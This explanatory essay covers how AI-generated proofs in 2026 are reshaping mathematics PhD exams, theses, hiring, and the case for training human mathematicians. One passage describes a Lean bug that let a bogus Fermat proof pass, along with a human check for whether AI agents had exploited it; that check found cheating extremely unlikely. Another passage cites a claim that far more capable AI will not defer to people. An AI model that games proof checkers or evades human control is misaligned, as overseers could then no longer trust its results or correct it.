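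Some students were hopeful as well. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, used to face 500-page textbooks without knowing whether they contained anything useful for his research. Now he uses AI, at $200 a month, to find the results he needs, and he feels more motivated to study them.

Jacob Tsimerman, another new Fields medallist, was much more pessimistic. He expected AI to become better than professional mathematicians at their present work very soon, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. According to Koberda's *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), Tsimerman has also stopped taking graduate students because he worries that a conventional project might prepare them for a career that will no longer exist in recognizable form.

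The optimism in Philadelphia is compatible with the survey. The interviews took place before the Navier–Stokes result and mostly covered whether AI was useful in people's own research. A tenured professor can benefit from a tool that makes it harder for a student to find a thesis problem or a job. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon said at the Congress that people earlier in their careers were generally more anxious. The interviewees weren't chosen at random, so the interviews can't show which view was more common.

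### Proposals for exams, theses and hiring

Universities could once reasonably treat an original thesis as proof that its author was a capable mathematician. Koberda argues that they no longer can, because a person can now get a research-level proof from a machine without understanding it. He proposes that students do part of their training without AI, so that they learn to judge its output, and part with as much AI as they can use well. He admits that nobody yet knows which tasks a student can safely hand over. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, programmers learned less when they had an AI assistant, which suggests that the choice of tasks affects how much students learn.

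Examinations could test judgment more directly. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, suggests using 20% to 30% of a written qualifying exam to test whether students can find and repair mistakes. Students would normally take the exam without AI. One sample question gives them the false claim that a sequence of functions must converge uniformly if it converges at every point and its integrals also converge. (Uniform convergence means that the functions get close to their limit everywhere at once.)

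A student could disprove the claim with the functions *xⁿ* between 0 and 1. For any *x* below 1, *xⁿ* shrinks to 0 as *n* grows. The area under the curve is 1/(*n* + 1), which also shrinks to 0. But however large *n* is, *xⁿ* is above ½ for some *x* just below 1, so the convergence isn't uniform. The student also has to give a similar statement that is true. One answer is that convergence on a closed interval is uniform if the functions and their limit are continuous and no function rises above the one before it. The example doesn't meet these conditions because its limit jumps from 0 to 1 at the end of the interval.

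In an oral exam, Glickenstein would ask where a proof uses each assumption, what goes wrong without it, and what the student would try if the method failed. A student who had memorized a machine's proof would probably struggle with these unexpected questions. But Koberda points out that shyness, disability or an unfamiliar language can also make a student perform badly, so examiners should consider other evidence too.

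Koberda would keep the original result in the thesis and have the student also explain where the problem came from, which approaches failed and what other mathematicians should learn from the work. The thesis would also state which tasks the student gave to a machine and how the student checked the results. At the defence, examiners could change an assumption or ask the student to reconstruct part of the argument. Glickenstein would exclude any claim that the student could not defend without help.

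In September 2026, 24 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss doctoral training. They offered their recommendations as a starting point for discussion in each department, according to *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (Harvard Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications, 2026). D'Agostino reports that one recommendation was to teach students to explain their work to other mathematicians and to the public, and to require this skill for the degree.

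A second meeting at Harvard, in October, dealt with research and hiring. The 32 participants wanted departments to give less credit for being first to prove a result, especially if AI could produce the proof with little effort. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends more credit for clear explanations, new questions, formalization and readable versions of important machine proofs. It also suggests that students whose partial results overlap with an AI's work should still get credit for the expertise they gained. Job applicants could submit explanatory videos, and for now departments might let them leave future plans out of their research statements.

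*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) also proposes that departments judge candidates by their talks, discussions, oral exams and mentoring as well as their papers. Park proposes paying mathematicians at research institutes to understand and simplify major machine proofs. They would be expected to produce an explanation rather than a new theorem.

One department would find it difficult to change what counts in hiring on its own. A student who spends two years explaining a machine's proof will probably apply for jobs at many universities, and the work will help only if those universities value it. The new criteria could also be less fair. Koberda warns that judgment and taste are harder to measure than theorems, so famous professors might gain even more power to decide who succeeds. Several examiners from different places would reduce that risk.

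### What universities have adopted

Universities have mostly adopted rules about using AI. Notre Dame's mathematics department bans AI-generated content from comprehensive exams and theses unless the student has approval under specified conditions. Oxford's Mathematical Institute allows master's students to use AI for literature searches and grammar in their dissertations, but not for substantial writing. The University of Georgia requires the advisory committee's permission for any use of generative AI in a thesis, and Auburn has a similar policy. Glickenstein points out that most such policies depend on students following them. A thesis defence with probing questions would provide a check even if a student lied about using AI.

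Glickenstein and Koberda argue for the new exams and theses they propose, but give no results from departments that have tried them. Duluth has tested changes to how students choose problems and use AI, but only for one summer. A department could begin a better test by adding Glickenstein's questions to an existing exam and comparing students' scores with how well the students later explain and extend their own research.

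More oral exams and detailed feedback would also take more of professors' time. Harvard CMSA accepts that its recommendations may add to professors' work during the transition. This would be especially difficult for a department that has stopped hiring, although fewer students would leave more time for each one.

Some universities already teach the skill that participants in the September meeting wanted to require. Duke's doctoral students take a seminar and two courses on teaching, and a coordinator later observes each of them in class twice a semester. Dartmouth's students spend a term studying how people learn mathematics before they teach their own courses. Dartmouth paused admissions anyway, so departments that change their training to suit AI will still have to persuade their universities to pay for it.

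## Whether many human mathematicians are needed when machines prove theorems

Mathematicians who want universities to keep paying for training now have to explain why people should learn to do something that machines do faster, and many tried to during 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a range of opinion in the profession, from total opposition to AI in mathematics to support for research done without people.

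In *The Dialectical Theorem*, Koberda and Kontorovich (2026) suggest testing whether human mathematicians are needed by assuming that AI can solve alone any problem it could solve with a person's help, and that it explains results and chooses questions better than people do. Neither believes this is true yet, but Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, expects AI to be as creative as the best living mathematicians fairly soon. An argument that depends on a current weakness of AI could therefore fail before today's students finish their doctorates.

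### Checking what machines conclude

Park argues that governments and companies are starting to rely on AI in areas such as finance and military logistics, where mistakes can do serious harm. People outside the AI companies must therefore be able to check which question a system actually answered and whether its conclusion follows. Park thinks this takes years of mathematical training, so the country has to keep providing it.

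One of Park's examples is a small neural network that researchers trained to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. When they examined the network's internal calculations, they found that it added numbers by turning them into rotations around a circle. They could recognize this only because they knew Fourier analysis, the mathematics of waves and rotations. The example supports Park's argument, but the work took only a few researchers, and many undergraduates learn Fourier analysis.

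Computers can also do much of the checking. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a verification of the Riemann hypothesis that the organizations behind Lean and its library published on 21 November 2026.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a harder case for Park. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap two months into the checking. Wiles needed a year to close it, with help from his former student Richard Taylor.

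In August 2026, dozens of AI agents at Anthropic wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who set out to test whether they could, occasionally told them what to work on next. People wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones.

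Their proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main library. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalize the same theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the agents' output would have cost about $300,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

The agents relied on a great deal of human work. They followed a published account of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other. But computers can go on using that work even if nobody trains another number theorist. The agents' reliance on many mathematicians' past work is therefore only weak evidence that machines will need as many mathematicians in future.

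Somebody also has to check that the proof-checking software works. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, since fixed, that let a very short bogus proof of the theorem pass. To look for signs that Anthropic's agents had exploited a bug of this kind, Buzzard compiled the code himself and inspected about 100 unusual lines. He concluded that cheating was extremely unlikely. This work was useful, but it needed only one mathematician and some software. Trail of Bits is a security company, so the people who find such bugs don't have to be mathematicians.

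Checking gets harder when the question isn't purely mathematical. *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026) gives the example of an AI that designs a one-terawatt fusion power plant using principles nobody has thought of. The AI might prove that a mathematical model of the plant is safe, but people would still have to ask whether real materials behave as the model assumes, and what happens to the energy inside when the plant shuts down.

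Involving people could make the decision worse, however. Sahai concedes that it doesn't automatically help, and links to a review of experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. If machines become better than engineers at judging models, the case for human control can't rest on accuracy. Sahai thinks people should be able to understand their options and decide what kind of world to build. Park argues that no institution can stand behind a verdict that nobody understands. These are good reasons for some people to understand each major decision, but for a power plant most of those people would be physicists and engineers.

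Park proposes public institutions where mathematicians and other specialists would test advanced AI systems. If these institutions employed 1,000 mathematicians for 25 years each, they would need to hire 40 a year. Even if only one graduate in ten were suitable and willing, 400 doctorates a year would be enough, and American universities award about 2,000 in mathematics and statistics. AI companies need mathematicians too. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes an argument that the companies get much of their talent from universities and that many unsolved problems in AI safety are mathematical. Their hiring would raise the number of doctorates needed above 400, but nobody has estimated by how much.

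In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) argues for training far more people. He wants numerate people throughout government, industry and daily life as "a form of defense in depth" against blind trust in machines. This argument could justify teaching mathematics to millions, but mostly at school and in undergraduate courses.

### Understanding what machines prove

People may still need to digest a proof after a computer has checked it. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu reports that the mathematician Terence Tao regards digestion as subjective work that moves at a human pace. Park argues that the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture became knowledge only because a trained community could receive it.

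Erdős's best arrangement of points was a square grid. Because 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² both equal 65, a point well inside a grid with whole-number coordinates has 16 others exactly √65 away. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes those distances 1. Larger grids allow more neighbours at the same distance, but the number of these neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

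OpenAI's model found arrangements of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs one unit apart, where ε is a fixed positive number. It took the points from a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, in which the number of neighbours one unit away grows much faster than in the grid.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and colleagues verified, simplified and generalized the model's proof. The proof had used many different primes, but Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, realized that a single prime was enough. Their version gives an ε of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin raised it to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), which came out the same day.

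Mathematicians built on this work in the same month, when Thomas Bloom, Sawin and others published *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), which cites the companion paper. The conjecture was that any finite set of numbers must produce nearly the maximum possible number of either different sums or different products.

It is less clear that the human version was necessary. Bloom called the original proof completely valid, and another of the nine, Arul Shankar, found it quite well written. Daniel Litt, who checked it for OpenAI, quickly convinced himself that it was right. Other mathematicians could probably have built on it without the companion paper, though perhaps more slowly.

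Machines may also take over explaining mathematics. *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) predicts that people who believe AI is inherently unable to write exposition or build theories will be disappointed. In August, Anthropic (2026) released a paper by its model Claude on the Riemann zeta function, with a formalization and Claude's explanation of how it found the result. Claude then revised the paper to make the proof clearer.

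Aougab (2026) replies in *Navigating the AI Crisis* that AI can't, by definition, be better than humans at human-to-human conversation. That is true, but a student might still learn more from AI than from other people.

A better reply is that even a perfect explanation needs a reader who can follow it. Victor Wang, another of the nine, estimated that the companion paper requires algebraic number theory from the first or second semester of graduate school. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers wrote that he didn't have the background to assess the disproof in detail. AI could therefore reduce the number of people who write explanations, but readers would still need years of training. Wang also suspected that the group would have been less willing to check a longer argument.

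Human review is already a bottleneck in formalization. Mathlib has more than 600 submissions in its active review queue and does not accept reviews by AI, so the Fermat proof can't go into the library in its present form. Buzzard's grant still commits him to adding basic number theory to Mathlib and to writing a document that helps people explore the modern proof. But the shortage of reviewers exists partly because people want a library they can read and maintain, and a library that only had to be correct would need far fewer reviewers.

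Some uses of a theorem also don't require people to understand it, because AI systems can build on one another's results. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) asks what will happen as these systems go beyond the mathematics that people have digested. Some mathematicians would accept results that people don't understand. According to Physics World (2026), Yang-Hui He said he wanted to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if mathematicians had to "become priests to oracles". The argument that mathematicians are needed to digest results therefore works only for those who think people should understand the mathematics.

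The number of mathematicians needed depends on how much of the machines' work they should understand. Sahai imagines many research groups, each spending a term or a year on an extraordinary set of ideas from an AI. The table applies this to the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, assuming groups of five and four-month terms.

| Papers studied | Years of work at one term each | Years of work at one year each |
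|---|---|---|
| All 722 | 1,203 | 3,610 |
| The most important 36 | 60 | 180 |

Braverman estimates that the United States has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians. Studying every paper would therefore take between 15% and 45% of them a full year, while studying the most important 5% would take at most 180 people. Some of these people could be graduate students, since the companion paper requires only one or two semesters of background. If AI companies release papers like this every month, studying them could justify having more mathematicians than there are now, but only if most of the papers are worth the effort.

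### Keeping a reserve

Sahai wants to maintain a "deployable intellectual reserve" of mathematically skilled people who could help society understand important discoveries, including ones far from their usual subjects. Etingof and Gerovitch also describe mathematicians as an intellectual reserve. A new researcher takes about ten years to train, so the reserve has to exist before anyone needs it.

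AI tutors might shorten those ten years, but Park argues that they can't replace years of supervised practice. Etingof and Gerovitch note that universities still teach in person even though excellent texts and lectures have long been available online. Kontorovich adds that pupils hated learning on screens during the pandemic, even from live teachers, and that massive open online courses flopped.

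This is reasonable evidence about what most students want, but rebuilding a speciality might take only a few dozen unusually determined people. Kontorovich accepts that people with enough drive may learn better from AI than from a class. Koberda worries that a future AI could even become better company than most humans. But no country has rebuilt a research community with AI tutors, and a government that disbanded its mathematicians because it expected to rebuild that way could not recover quickly if it was wrong.

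Keeping a reserve of trained mathematicians costs money, as insurance does. Suppose that 1,000 extra mathematicians cost $200 million a year, and that each year there is a 1% chance of an emergency in which having them avoids a ten-year delay while others are trained. The reserve is worth its cost if avoiding that delay is worth at least $20 billion, or $2 billion per year of delay. If AI tutors cut the training time to five years, the threshold would rise to $4 billion per year of delay.

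The reserve may cost less, because mathematicians can teach while they wait. Etingof and Gerovitch also point out that donors have endowed a noticeable share of mathematical posts, and that universities generally can't use the money for anything else. Part of the reserve may therefore survive even if governments lose interest.

Kontorovich thinks academic mathematics could survive without any outside funding. Some universities may close their mathematics departments, but he expects those that keep them to do better, and other universities to notice. Koberda replies that this process could take decades, long enough to break the continuity of mathematical culture. The hollowing-out calculation partly supports Koberda, because a field can keep all its senior people for 25 years after its intake halves. A university that stopped training mathematicians might look no worse than its rivals for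 most of that time.

Since nobody can predict which subject will matter, a reserve should cover as many as possible. The earlier example of 200 specialities with ten experts each gives a reserve of 2,000 people, all with research experience beyond the doctorate. With 35-year careers, they would need about 57 successors a year. The field would have to train several times that number to find enough good ones, but the need for a reserve alone would probably not justify 2,000 American doctorates a year.

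### Doing mathematics for its own sake

Aougab argues that mathematics is by definition a human practice, like dancing or speaking. People do it because they love it and because it deepens their understanding of the world and of one another. So as long as there are people, machines could not do all the mathematics, just as they could not do all the dancing. But people could lose the chance to become experts as part of their jobs, and Aougab thinks it would be terribly bleak if even fewer people had time to think about mathematics.

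This argument passes Koberda and Kontorovich's test more easily than the others, because better machines don't make the activity less human. But that doesn't mean taxpayers should fund the activity. Most people who dance or play chess do it at their own expense. Aougab partly accepts this, and writes that losing the career of research mathematician might not be so bad if a universal basic income gave people time for their own mathematics. That would be an argument for giving everyone more free time, but not for funding doctoral programmes in particular.

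Kontorovich offers a more practical reason to pay for training. He believes that people who can think deeply have richer lives, and that pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn how. One of his examples is Abraham Lincoln, who studied Euclid to find out what it meant to demonstrate something. Koberda asks why people wouldn't choose a less frustrating route to the same goal. Lincoln's example is also a better argument for a few months of geometry than for a doctorate.

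Employing research mathematicians at least costs little. Braverman compares America's 8,000 academic research mathematicians with the roughly 4,000 general and operations managers in one part of the paper trade. If each mathematician cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $1.6 billion, or about $5 per American. But other scholars and artists could make the same argument, so the low cost doesn't show that mathematics deserves the money more than their work does.

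If mathematics is valuable mainly to the people who do it, everyone who wants to learn it should be able to, up to whatever level they can enjoy. For many people that would mean a good school course, a university class or a local club. A government couldn't use this argument to decide whether to fund 200 doctorates or 2,000. That would be a political choice, like deciding how many orchestras to support.

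### Whether better tools mean fewer mathematicians

Even if society wants people to check and understand machine mathematics, AI could help each of them do more. The number of people required is

(results to understand × time per result) / working time per person

If AI produces ten times as many results worth understanding and people understand each one three times as fast, the field needs 3.3 times as many people. If it produces three times as many results and people understand each one ten times as fast, the field needs 30% as many.

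Sahai answers that human biology limits how fast anyone can understand something deeply, so more discoveries will require more people. This limit is a good reason to doubt that understanding can speed up indefinitely, because even when AI finds the relevant literature and works out examples, a reader still has to think the argument through. But it is a weaker reason to expect a larger profession, since governments can respond to more results by paying people to understand only a few of them.

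The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Litt described a worst case of this kind at an OpenAI summit, in which AI would produce so much advanced research that there would be little incentive to keep human experts. Litt thought this unlikely but said that mathematicians urgently needed to adapt.

In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Po-Shen Loh (2026) is much more optimistic about jobs. He starts from the principle that people should help humanity flourish. He observes that no highly intelligent species has ever handed control of its future to a much less capable one, so people can't expect a far more capable AI to defer to them. He argues that if an industry commits itself to human flourishing, and therefore to human leadership, advances in AI will create more necessary jobs than the industry can fill, and that this shortage of people will eventually slow AI's progress.

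This conclusion depends on the commitment to human supervision. A company that let AI act unsupervised wouldn't have to slow down when supervisors were scarce, and it could take business from companies that did. Governments could require supervision, but the jobs would then exist because the law required them. When Loh wrote, more than 7,000 people had signed one statement about mathematics and AI, which shows wide support for the cause but doesn't mean employers will pay for it.

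In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) disputes the statement's claim that the effect of AI on mathematics will depend largely on the people who control the technology. He thinks it will depend more on how well mathematicians adapt. He argues that if explaining machine proofs is so important, mathematicians are free to reward it with pay and promotions. He also suggests that someone may find a way to make AI produce and teach mathematical understanding, and that mathematicians are the best people to lead that work.

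*Lessons from Chess* (2026) also urges mathematicians to adapt quickly. It warns that if they don't, leading departments could in ten years be "full of old people working on problems nobody cares about."

Cowen is right that mathematicians decide much of what counts as good work in their field, but they have much less control over the number of posts. Dartmouth's mathematics professors learned in November that the college would admit no doctoral students, and voting to reward explanation might not have changed that. Cowen expects funding for mathematics to rise considerably in the medium term because the subject suddenly matters more. But much of that money could go to computing or to AI companies, and a department would still need a separate reason to spend its share on students.
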